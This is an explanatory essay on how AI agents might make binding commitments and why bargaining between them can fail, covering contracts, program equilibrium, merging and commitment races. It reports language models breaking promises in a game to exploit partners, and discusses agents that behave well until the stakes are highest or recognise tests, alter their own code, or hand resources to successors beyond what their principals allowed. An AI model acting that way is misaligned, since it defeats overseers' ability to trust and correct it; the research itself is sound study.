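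Goldstein's argument applies only to AI systems in a middle range of power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat to humanity. Vastly stronger ones would lose almost nothing by fighting, so they would gain little by settling instead. He compares that case to people stepping on ant-hills.

### What better monitoring can do

AI might also make it easier for rivals to observe each other. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help governments to monitor arms-control agreements and to judge one another more accurately. When rivals fail to settle because they disagree about who would win, as Russia and Japan did, reliable information could make a settlement possible. But in the example of A and B, B fights even though each side already knows everything about the other's strength.

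Monitoring helps B more if it allows A to limit its own growth. Suppose A limits its growth so that B's chance of winning a later war falls to 0.25 instead of 0.2. A later war would then give A 57.50, so A would concede up to 32.50 of the remaining 90. With the 10 that A can hand over today, B would get up to 42.50 from peace, more than the 40 it would get from attacking today. A would keep 57.50, which is also more than it would get if B attacked, so A benefits from limiting its growth. Goldstein recommends this kind of limit for AI systems, including restrictions on their ability to improve other AI systems.

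The limit is another promise that A could break. Monitoring can make that promise believable if B would discover a violation while B's chance of winning was still close to 0.5, because A would then expect to be attacked for cheating. A month-long inspection would be adequate for a rival building shipyards over ten years, but not for one whose AI systems might give it a decisive advantage within a week.

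Proving that something doesn't exist is also difficult. Patell and Guest point out that rivals would need to know that the AI systems they could inspect lacked dangerous abilities and that there were no hidden systems elsewhere. Ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. A system that passed an inspection might also change afterwards, since anyone with access to the model itself can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

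More information can make war more likely. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will become stronger, and that otherwise B will still have a 50% chance of winning later. If power does not shift, A would concede as much as 55 of the remaining 90. B could then get up to 51.50 on average by keeping the peace, so it may prefer to wait. If B learned through perfect monitoring that the shift was certain, it could get at most 38 from peace and would attack. Patell and Guest make the related point that promises of restraint do not have to be completely convincing when a rival is unsure whether overwhelming power is possible, who will get it, or how they would use it.

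Powell sees a similar pattern in the years before the Second World War. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made a series of concessions. As it learned more, it became increasingly convinced that he wanted more than it would ever concede, and it became more willing to fight.

### Would capable agents avoid wasteful conflict anyway?

An optimist might reply that very capable agents would always find an alternative to fighting. Both A and B lose by fighting, so both have a reason to look for one, and better reasoners should find options that people miss. Rendall and colleagues list the ability to make binding commitments among the possible benefits of very advanced AI. Agents that can invent new medicines might also invent a way for A to make a binding promise of the 35.

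Greater intelligence would prevent some wars. Leaders who reasoned better could correct false optimism about who would win, find a way to divide something that seemed indivisible, or design a payment schedule that kept pace with a gradual shift in power. Fearon does not claim that all wars are rational, and these leaders would also avoid wars caused by simple mistakes.

But A and B are both reasoning correctly, including when B compares 40 with 38. A more capable A might be better at thinking of settlements, but it would also be better at recognising when it would gain by breaking one, and a more capable B would foresee this. The claim that capable agents would always avoid wasteful conflict therefore needs the further premise that they can always bind themselves to a settlement in a way the other side can check.

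This premise may be true of some agents. Contracts, or programs that other agents can read, might bind them in ways that people can't be bound. An agent might also value keeping its word as an end in itself. A gains 27 if it offers B the minimum instead of the 35 it promised, so B could rely on A to pay if A would give up more than 27 to avoid breaking a promise. B would still have to tell whether A had such scruples or only claimed to, and would need some assurance that A would keep them as it became more powerful.

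B has to be able to check A's commitment before B gives up its own chance to fight. If B has to decide today and A's engineers will not have a reliable method until next year, A cannot reassure B.

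## How AI agents might bind themselves to agreements

A promise is binding if whoever made it cannot break it, or would lose more than they gained by breaking it. People mostly use courts and deposits to make promises binding. AI agents could use these too. Because they are software, they might also show each other their programs or hand control to a new system that serves both agents.

### Contracts with an outside enforcer

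An outside enforcer can enforce an agreement without knowing what an agent intends. For example, if money is held in escrow until a silencer works, the account's operator only has to check the silencer, and an owner's agent that plans to cheat still can't get the money early.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested how much enforceable contracts help language models. In their game, CT-Bench, two agents called Red and Blue try to cross a board of sixteen coloured squares from one corner to the opposite corner. An agent uses up a chip of the matching colour for each square it enters. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips, so on many boards at least one of them can't cross without the other's help. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has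 left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. Both agents were instructed to care only about their own score.

In the main version of the game, an agent could promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves in return for a similar promise, but it was free to refuse when the time came. Keeping a promise meant giving up a chip worth 5 points, so an agent that no longer needed help gained by breaking its promise.

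Before the game started, the agents could also negotiate a contract. Wyse and colleagues tried three types:

- A tile contract lists the squares that each agent will pay for, and the game's software makes the payments automatically.
- A plain-language contract covers the same kind of terms but has no formal text. Another language model acts as a judge, rereading the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covers the next move.
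- A points contract makes an agent that reaches the goal give up to 20 of its points to its partner, so the partner has a reason to help.

Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. The table shows how often the models broke their promises when there was no contract, and how much of the highest possible joint score they achieved with and without a tile contract.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Joint score, no contract | Joint score, tile contract |
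|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 91% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 72% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 66% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 52% | 82% |

Tile contracts raised the average joint score from 77% to 89%, but nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. The agents did better because they had less need to trust each other. With a tile contract, they made 38% fewer non-binding arrangements. The contracts did not make them much more honest, since they still broke 29% of these arrangements, compared with 32% without a contract.

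The average joint score was 78% with points contracts and 75% with plain-language ones. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both agents reached the goal in 46% of games with a plain-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a tile contract. Plain-language and tile contracts covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few. Agents with a plain-language contract then made fewer extra arrangements, often reasoning that the contract already gave them what they needed. The judge was wrong about 3 of the 1,155 moves it approved. Wyse and colleagues did not report how often the judge refused a payment that was due.

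Games between copies of the same model cannot show what happens when a reliable model meets an unreliable one. Wyse and colleagues also ran a smaller test with mixed pairs, on boards where each agent needed the other. Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 broke 28 of its 109 promises to Haiku. GPT-4.1 averaged about 70 points and Haiku about 62. When tile contracts enforced their agreements, both scored about 60, which removed GPT-4.1's advantage but slightly lowered their combined score.

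When Qwen3-30B moved first, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1 and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. When a tile contract made Qwen keep its promises, both agents scored higher, with Qwen at 65.2 and GPT-4.1 at 48.5.

All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep agreements more or less often. The game also enforced agreements almost perfectly. Neither agent could hide its chips or bribe the judge, and an agent that ran out of chips it owed scored zero immediately. The experiment therefore shows that agents can use reliable enforcement when they have it. Outside a game, an enforcer needs something to seize. A court can order a company to pay, but it gains nothing by punishing software that the company can delete.

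### Programs that read each other

Where no outside enforcer is available, two agents might still be able to rely on each other if each can read the other's program.

Suppose the neighbour's agent decides whether to pay 82.50 at the same time as the owner's agent decides whether to install the silencer. The table shows what each would gain or lose compared with no deal.

| | Owner installs | Owner does not install |
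|---|---|---|
| Neighbour pays | Each gains 17.50 | Neighbour loses 82.50, owner gains 82.50 |
| Neighbour does not pay | Neighbour gains 100, owner loses 65 | Neither gains anything |

Each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, the noise continues and neither gains anything. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the dilemma in which each side submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's text first. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither side could do better by submitting a different program. Suppose both sides submit "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". The neighbour cooperates by paying and the owner by installing the silencer, and a side that doesn't do its part defects.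 The two programs are identical, so they cooperate and each side gains 17.50. If the owner submits any other program, the neighbour's program does not pay, so the owner cannot gain more than zero.

This solution needs no court, but an extra space in one program is enough to make both defect. Two firms that wrote their programs separately would almost certainly fail to cooperate, even if both wanted to. They would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, including the price.

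A more robust program responds to what the other program does rather than how its code is written. One example, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, this seems circular, because each is searching for a proof about a program that is also searching for a proof.

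Barász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) showed in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the two copies cooperate. Their argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The formal system can prove this from the text of the programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

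As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, FairBot doesn't need to check whether the other program is a copy. It also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. But the original FairBot may search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a similar result for a FairBot that stops searching at a fixed limit. Two copies of this version defect if the limit is too low to complete any proof, but cooperate once it is high enough.

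Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other instead of relying on proofs. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would treat it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but each layer has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating unconditionally. This happens after about a hundred layers on average, and every layer above then cooperates too. Against this program, an owner whose program always defects would get the neighbour's money only 1% of the time, for an average gain of about 0.83 instead of 17.50.

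Software can already do some of this for simple programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what happens in every pairing of eight such programs. People wrote some of the proofs, and an AI system built on Claude models produced others. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote Python programs that read and responded to each other's code, and the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses a language model to interpret an opponent's code without formally proving anything. This is more practical than FairBot's method, but a model that usually interprets code correctly gives less assurance than a proof, and an opponent could write code to mislead it.

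### Secrets that agents reveal on conditions

FairBot and similar programs can make a known deal binding, but they do not help if one side refuses to reveal a fact that the deal depends on. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) was the first study of program equilibrium with private information. Its main example is a country that can prove its strength only by exposing a weakness.

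Suppose North and South dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. South has a 10% chance of being strong. It would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak, so a strong South would want at least 70, while a weak South would accept 10. Offering 70 would leave North with 30, while offering 10 would leave it with 82 on average, even with the risk of war. North therefore does better by offering 10, but if South is strong, it rejects the offer and they fight.

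South could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. If North then attacked that site, it would gain 5 and South would lose 15. North will not attack without this information, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Even if North responded to the inspection by offering 80, South would have only 65 left after the attack, which is less than the 70 it expects from war. A strong South therefore refuses the inspection.

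Di Giovanni and Clifton consider devices that can make disclosure depend on the other side's commitments. South's device would reveal South's strength only if North's device bound North to offer a strong South 80 and not to exploit the weak point. A strong South would then get 80 and North 20, so each would gain 10 by avoiding the war.

They prove that devices of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to punish it. This includes every efficient outcome. The result rests on several assumptions:

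- Each side can prove its secret and cannot prove a false one.
- Each device can make its actions and its disclosures depend on the devices that the other sides have chosen.
- The sides start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is.
- They can all see a random signal that none of them can manipulate.

The theorem also shows only that an efficient outcome can be stable, not that the two sides will choose devices designed to reach the same one.

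The result doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because that theorem applies when traders can lie about their values. Conditional disclosure is more useful for secrets that inspectors can check, such as the size of an army, than for preferences.

Di Giovanni and Clifton also designed simulation-based programs that work almost as well as the ideal devices. If the programs cooperate unconditionally 1% of the time, a side that departs from the plan can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The programs have no access to their depth in the chain of simulations. If they did, a program could be written to cooperate whenever it was being simulated and defect when its action counted.

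Reading an agent's program could reveal its private information. One remedy is to store that information separately from the code that makes decisions. Another is for each agent to put a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the agents agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send anything else, the environment deletes everything inside it. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal that no existing institution or AI system could meet.

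### Merging instead of trading

Two agents would not need to rely on each other's promises if they gave control to a single new system that served both. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this to two companies choosing whether to trade or merge. A merger avoids some of the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and dealing with hidden information, but the combined company has more trouble getting its managers and staff to serve its interests. Dai suggests that merging may be more attractive for AI systems, because they could build a third AI to serve them both.

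The usual proposal assumes that each agent has a utility function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a score. The successor would maximise a weighted total of the two scores. In the example of A and B, both states would give the successor control of the resource while they were still equally strong, so A could not later use its greater strength to keep B's share.

The agents could first negotiate the design of a successor and build it in a place both can monitor. They would then transfer their resources to it in small steps, so that neither risked much at a time, and finally shut themselves down. Each side would have to verify the successor, which may be easier than verifying a rival, since both would have watched it being built. But a more capable side might hide a flaw that the other could not recognise, or keep a copy of itself.

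One objection to a merger is that a successor maximizing a weighted sum of A's and B's scores may give everything to one of them. Suppose it controls 100 units of a resource, and each unit can produce either 3 points for A or 1 point for B. With equal weights, the total is highest when A gets everything. Raising B's weight changes nothing until it is more than three times A's, and then B gets everything. A fair merger would therefore need a different rule, such as a guaranteed share for each side. The agents would still have to bargain over the shares, and merging would not make that easier.

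Another problem is that agents with different beliefs may end up betting against each other when they merge. If A thinks a certain discovery is likely and B doubts it, both may prefer a merged agent that favours A if the discovery happens and B if it does not. The side with the better predictions may then end up with most of the influence.

A more basic objection is that an AI system may not have a utility function that can be separated from the rest of the system and merged. Its goals may depend on the whole of a large neural network, as a person's depend on the whole brain. Supporters of merging reply that agents with clearly separated goals would cooperate better and might displace the others. That may happen in the long run, but today's agents cannot merge this way. An agent also has no right to give its principal's property to a new system without the principal's permission. A principal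 who wanted to remain able to correct or shut down the agent would have good reason to refuse. But if the principal can still change the agent, it would be an unreliable partner for an agent that nobody can change.

### Agreements before anyone knows who will be stronger

In the example of A and B, both states knew which of them was growing stronger. Rivals who do not yet know which of them will win may both want to share what the winner would otherwise take. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers deals that rivals could make before rapid progress in AI determines which of them will dominate.

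Forethought considers a case in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining overwhelming power. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. Forethought assumes that both value resources logarithmically, meaning that every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. Going from 1 unit to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, so a 50% chance of winning is worth two, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The deal would give each side fifty times that amount.

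The gain comes entirely from the dislike of risk. A government that valued every unit equally would slightly prefer the gamble, which averages 5,000.5 units. Under the logarithmic assumption, both sides prefer an even split to the gamble as long as each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. If one side's chance rises to 95%, the gamble is worth about 6,300 units to it, so it will refuse 5,000. An unequal split could still suit both sides, but they have less to gain from it, and a side that is certain to win has no reason to share.

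Uncertainty makes both sides willing to sign, but the commitment problem returns once the eventual winner knows that it could gain 5,000 units by breaking the agreement. Forethought recognises this problem and considers several ways to reduce it:

- The two sides could grow in step, with each ready to retaliate if the other gets ahead. This works only if each can observe the other, no single violation is decisive and both care enough about the future.
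- They could sign shorter agreements and renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, when the signatories would know more about what they were sharing. But each side might race to become stronger before the next negotiation, and the stronger one could then demand better terms.
- Each could install an AI system that would damage its own side if it broke the deal. The other side would have to inspect the system and make sure that it worked as described.
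- They could jointly build an enforcer powerful enough to punish either of them. Each would then have a strong reason to try to capture it.

Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these would work but is "more hopeful than not".

Individuals can make early deals too. Someone who worries about ending up poor might promise part of any future windfall to a less cautious person in return for a guaranteed minimum. They can't put a windfall that may never exist in escrow, as they could with money they already have, and courts in many countries may not enforce a promise to hand it over. People may also sell their claims before they understand them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. Forethought suggests capping the share of their future resources that people can commit,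 perhaps at 10%.

### Can an agent prove what it will do?

Program equilibrium, merging and self-punishing devices all require an agent to prove what software will do. A FairBot program is short enough for another program to analyse, but most AI agents now run on neural networks, which contain billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but they can't tell from reading them how it will act in a new situation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how AI systems might make credible commitments, compares this to the difficulty of understanding a worm with only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped the connections between the neurons but still understand little about how these produce the worm's behaviour.

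Testing provides some evidence that an agent will keep its promises. But if an agent would break its promise in one situation out of a thousand, there is a 37% chance that a thousand random tests will miss it. About 3,000 tests with no violations would give reasonable confidence that violations are rarer than that, as long as the tests resemble the situations that matter. The tests may not resemble them, because an agent that could gain by cheating once, when the stakes are highest, has reason to behave well until then. It may also recognise when it is being tested.

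A much more capable system could examine both agents and vouch for them. The agents could build it together so that neither could secretly bias it. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that even such a system could read intentions directly from a neural network, and expects it to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The system might also cost more to run than the agreements were worth. A cheaper option is for agents that already understand each other to vouch for one another. If A trusts B because they have similar designs, and B trusts C because they have worked together, then B can confirm an agreement between A and C.

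Even a perfect understanding of one model would not cover its replacement. Secure hardware can certify that a machine is running the same weights the other side examined, but the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the information it receives. Developers often update their models, so a publisher that relied on an AI developer's agent for ten yearly payments would probably have to examine many versions of it. The two companies could agree to keep the original version, but it might then have security flaws that the developer could no longer fix.

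An owner can also get around one agent's promise by running another agent. The factory owner's agent might truthfully prove that it will never switch off the silencer, while the owner runs a second agent that will. The neighbour would have to know about everything that can reach the switch, not only the agent that made the promise. Reputation is also a weaker deterrent when agents can be replaced. If the owner's agent keeps the 82.50 without installing the silencer, it gains 65 more than it would from an honest deal. Losing four later deals worth 17.50 each would outweigh that gain, but if the owner can delete the agent and start another under a new name, the owner may not lose any deals.

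An AI agent's owner can override it. This matters little if a company is legally responsible for its agent's contracts, because the company has to pay even if it replaces the agent. Without a court, the other side would want proof that the owner cannot replace the agent or change its instructions. But the owner needs that power to correct an agent that makes mistakes or starts to act dangerously, so the agent whose promises are most credible may be unsafe to run.

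For this reason, it is often better to limit what the owner can do than to prove what the agent will do. The neighbour could ask for a lock that keeps the silencer running unless both sides agree to turn it off. An engineer can inspect a lock far more easily than a neural network, and the lock works whichever agent the owner uses. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that simple automatic mechanisms like this are too rigid for complicated agreements and can go wrong when something unexpected happens. If the silencer made the machine overheat, the lock would still keep the silencer running. The owner would want an exception for emergencies, and someone would then have to decide what counts as an emergency.

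## How the ability to commit can cause conflict

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to a demand. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to compromise. One of his examples is a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet that he will not pay more than a certain price.

The factory's neighbour could do something similar by signing a contract to forfeit 50 to a third party if they pay more than 70 for the silencer. Any higher price would then cost the neighbour more than 120, and the noise costs them only 100, so they would refuse it. The owner can either accept 70, which is 5 more than the silencer costs him, or get nothing. If he knows about the contract, he takes the 70, and the neighbour gets 30 of the 35 gained from the deal.

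This works only if the owner learns of the contract while he can still lower his price. If he has already irrevocably ordered his agent to accept no less than 95, no price satisfies both sides. The noise continues even though both know there is 35 to gain, and more talking cannot help because neither side can change its demand.

### A demand game

Suppose two agents, A and B, have to divide 100. Each commits to a High or a Low demand without seeing the other's choice.

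| | B demands High | B demands Low |
|---|---|---|
| A demands High | Neither gets anything | A gets 70, B gets 30 |
| A demands Low | A gets 30, B gets 70 | Each gets 50 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each agent does best by demanding the opposite of what the other demands, High or Low. In one equilibrium, A demands High and B demands Low, and in another they do the reverse. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each agent demands High with the same probability, *p*.

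If the other agent demands High with probability *p*, demanding High earns 70(1 − *p*) on average, and demanding Low earns 30*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 − 20*p*. An agent is willing to choose at random only if the two are equal, which happens when *p* is 0.4. If both agents choose this way, they both demand High at once 16% of the time and get nothing. Each earns 42 on average, compared with 50 if both always demanded Low.

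Conflict becomes rarer when it does more damage. If each side lost 50 whenever both demanded High, *p* would fall to 0.2, conflict would occur 4% of the time, and each side's expected payoff would be 46.

### The commitment race

If A can bind itself to High and show B that it has done so, B's best reply is Low, and A gets 70. B would like to do the same to A. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could push advanced AI systems into making hasty commitments with disastrous results. The argument has six steps:

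1. Some agents choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. They do not care whether someone bullied them into the situation they are in.
2. Such an agent gives in to a commitment that the other side has already made, if resisting would cost it more.
3. It also makes aggressive demands whenever it expects the other side to give in.
4. Whoever commits earlier therefore gets more, so each agent wants to commit before the other does.
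5. An agent that hurries has less time to learn about the other side and to think about what could go wrong.
6. Two agents may therefore bind themselves to incompatible demands before either knows what the other has done.

Which agent commits "earlier" depends on how much each knows about the other when it chooses, not necessarily on clock time. If B can predict A's commitment by studying how A reasons, B may give in before A has committed to anything.

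An agent can have a strong reason to hurry even when it sees the danger. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has already bound itself to High. If A chooses Low, it gets 30 either way, because B will choose High if it is still free. If A chooses High, it has an even chance of getting 70 or nothing, which is worth 35 on average. A should therefore choose High, as it should whenever it thinks the chance of a clash is below 57%. If each side lost 200 in a clash, A would take the risk only when the chance was below about 15%.

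Even very fast agents could clash if checking a commitment takes time. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each can verify the other's move only after a delay, both may lock in 60% before learning that the other has done the same.

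People seldom end up in races like this, partly because they have reputations to protect. Even a child who thinks only of consequences may refuse to hand over lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo accepts this, but thinks reputation may restrain AI systems less. They could make a lasting commitment by changing their own code, and some might be too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. One objection is that an AI gullible enough to rush into a commitment would fall for many other foolish arguments too, and so would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it. In the demand game, at least, the agent that rushes is responding correctly to incentives that are bad for both sides, rather than being foolish. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem will be a big one.

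### Possible ways out of the race

A could make its commitment conditional, demanding High unless B is already bound to High, in which case A would settle for Low. This would prevent a clash. But if B can read A's program before choosing, B will bind itself to High, because A will then back down and leave B with 70. DiGiovanni points out that AIs might foresee this and stick with unconditional demands.

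A tougher program would demand Low if B is bound to Low, and High otherwise. If B reads the program before committing, it chooses Low, because Low gets it 50 and High gets it nothing. But if B has already committed to High, the program also demands High and neither side gets anything.

Another approach is for A to refuse to be influenced, since B gains nothing by committing early if A will not react. An April 2025 essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence), proposed that an agent should not model the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now suggests only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. That would still be useful, since two agents that each insist on 51 have little reason to destroy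 the whole 100. But if neither agent looks at the other before choosing, they are playing the demand game again, where even well-informed agents clash 16% of the time.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a more deliberate way for an agent to avoid being influenced by another's commitments. Suppose Alice, an AI agent, wants to follow a sophisticated bargaining program but cannot yet prove that she will. Another agent, Bob, might bind himself to a high demand in the hope that she will adapt to it. Alice could close the channel through which she would learn of his commitments, such as a server they both trust, and show him that she has closed it. Bob would then have no reason to commit early. But he might do the same, and each might then make a high demand without seeing the other's.

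A cooling-off period might also help. If commitments became binding only a week after agents announced them, two agents that had both announced High would have time to notice the clash. They would still have to decide which should withdraw, and each would prefer to wait for the other to do so.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that letting agents inspect each other's programs could make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. Better verification is therefore not a complete solution to conflict.

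### Threats made to extract concessions

Some commitments are threats to do something that the threatener has no other reason to do. A factory owner makes this kind of threat if he buys a siren and offers to leave it off if his neighbour pays him 50 a month. The siren's only purpose is to make the neighbour worse off if they don't reach a deal. A factory owner who makes noise because silencers are expensive is not making this kind of threat, since he would make the noise even if nobody could pay him to stop.

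*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose that leaving would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, and that the advertisements would cost Bob $500.

If Alice has bound herself to carry out the threat and Bob gives in with probability *q*, she gains 300*q* − 100(1 − *q*) on average, so the threat is profitable if *q* is more than 1/4. Once she has made it, Bob loses less by giving in than by refusing, but if others learn that he gives in, he will receive more threats. Frictionless bargaining makes this worse because an agent can send the same threat to thousands of businesses at almost no cost.

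Bob could make such threats unprofitable by binding himself to refuse at least three-quarters of them. But this works only if Alice knows about his policy and believes it before she commits. If she thinks he is bluffing, or binds herself before she hears of his policy, she may end up running the advertisements, which would cost her $100 and Bob $500.

### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

DiGiovanni's model divides the interaction between two AI agents at a time *T*, the first moment when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. A program here is any procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if there is no agreement. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept this, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if Bob refuses.

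After *T*, the programs bargain. Each agent credibly reports its demands and what it would do if bargaining failed, such as walking away or attacking. Bargaining ends when the two agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones.

Much of the outcome may depend on what the agents do before *T*. At each moment, an agent can do one of three things:

- It can commit itself, either to a single program or to a partial restriction, such as never accepting less than half. It could also hand its remaining decisions to a successor.
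- It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other agent's commitments.
- It can prepare, by thinking longer or by developing better ways to make and check commitments.

The agents can act at different times and commit in stages. An agent might rule out a few dangerous options early and leave the rest open until it knows more.

DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is the best reply to what the other actually does. Before *T*, the agents have to choose while uncertain about each other, and their expectations may be wrong. In the demand game, suppose each agent thinks the other will choose High 30% of the time. High then appears to be worth 49 and Low 44, so both choose High, and conflict is certain rather than 16% likely. Both also choose High if each expects the equilibrium it likes best. Program equilibrium does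 not remove this risk, because the agents still have to choose programs that aim for the same division.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It includes only two agents, so it leaves out concern for reputation, one of the main reasons to doubt that commitment races would be common. It also leaves out decisions by the agents' developers. DiGiovanni calls these assumptions simplifications and plans to work out the model's implications later. So far, the model helps identify where bargaining could go wrong, but it does not predict how often it would.

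### Different standards of fairness

Two agents can make incompatible demands even if neither wants to exploit the other. An agent may bind itself to reject unfair offers so that nobody can take advantage of it. If both do this but have different ideas of what is fair, each may think the other is trying to exploit it.

For example, two companies might own a data centre with 100 units of capacity, which neither can use without the other's consent. Company A could use all 100 units, but company B could use at most 50. Each company values every unit it can use equally. Nash's solution gives each company 50 units. A different standard, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two-thirds, so A receives about 66.7 units and B about 33.3.

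If A's agent insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky division and B's agent insists on Nash's, their demands add up to 116.7, and the data centre stands idle. Both standards have reasonable arguments for them, and neither agent has miscalculated. Kokotajlo uses this pair of standards to describe two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullies and, many years later, go to war because they disagree about what counts as bullying.

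The risk of conflict is greater when different developers build the agents, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. Agents that fail to reach agreements during training usually get lower rewards, so they learn to reach agreements with partners like those they trained with. They may not learn to do so with an agent that another company trained separately. One agent might also take seriously a threat that the other considers an obvious bluff.

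Some evidence from people supports this. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The essay cites Henrich and colleagues, who found that average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students. In other studies, pairs from different cultures usually cooperated less than pairs from the same culture. The essay considers this only weak evidence, since distrust of strangers could also explain it.

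Two agents could try to agree on a standard before they bargain. But A gets 16.7 more under Kalai and Smorodinsky's standard than under Nash's, so choosing a standard is another bargaining problem. The essay suggests that developers may find it easier to agree than their more capable successors would, because they do not yet know which standard will favour them. They could, for example, choose compatible training methods. But developers in a close race may settle on different methods before they see what their rivals have done.

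An agent can also resist an unfair demand without always rejecting it. If A demands 66.7, B could accept with a probability just below 75%. A would then expect slightly less than 50, the share B considers fair, so it would gain nothing by demanding more. If A sincerely considers 66.7 fair and keeps demanding it, the two still reach a deal almost three-quarters of the time instead of never.

### Making threats less harmful

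Agents that can't always avoid conflict may be able to make it less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed the idea for people who let representatives play a game for them. The people can change their representatives' instructions together and be sure of an improvement without predicting how the game would have ended.

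The best-known example is a surrogate goal, an extra goal given to an agent as a harmless target for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a blog post in 2017.

In the dispute over the local market, Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money. The table shows the outcomes for the same figures as before.

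| | Alice threatens to run advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent gives in | Alice gains $300, Bob loses $300 | Alice gains $300, Bob loses $300 |
| Bob's agent refuses | Alice loses $100, Bob loses $500 | Alice loses $100, Bob loses nothing |

If Bob's agent gives in 60% of the time, Alice gains an average of $140 from either threat, but the new threat reduces Bob's average loss from $380 to $180. Alice has no reason to object, but also no reason to switch to the new threat. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. Alice could then get the same result by threatening to burn a little less than $100, so both sides would benefit.

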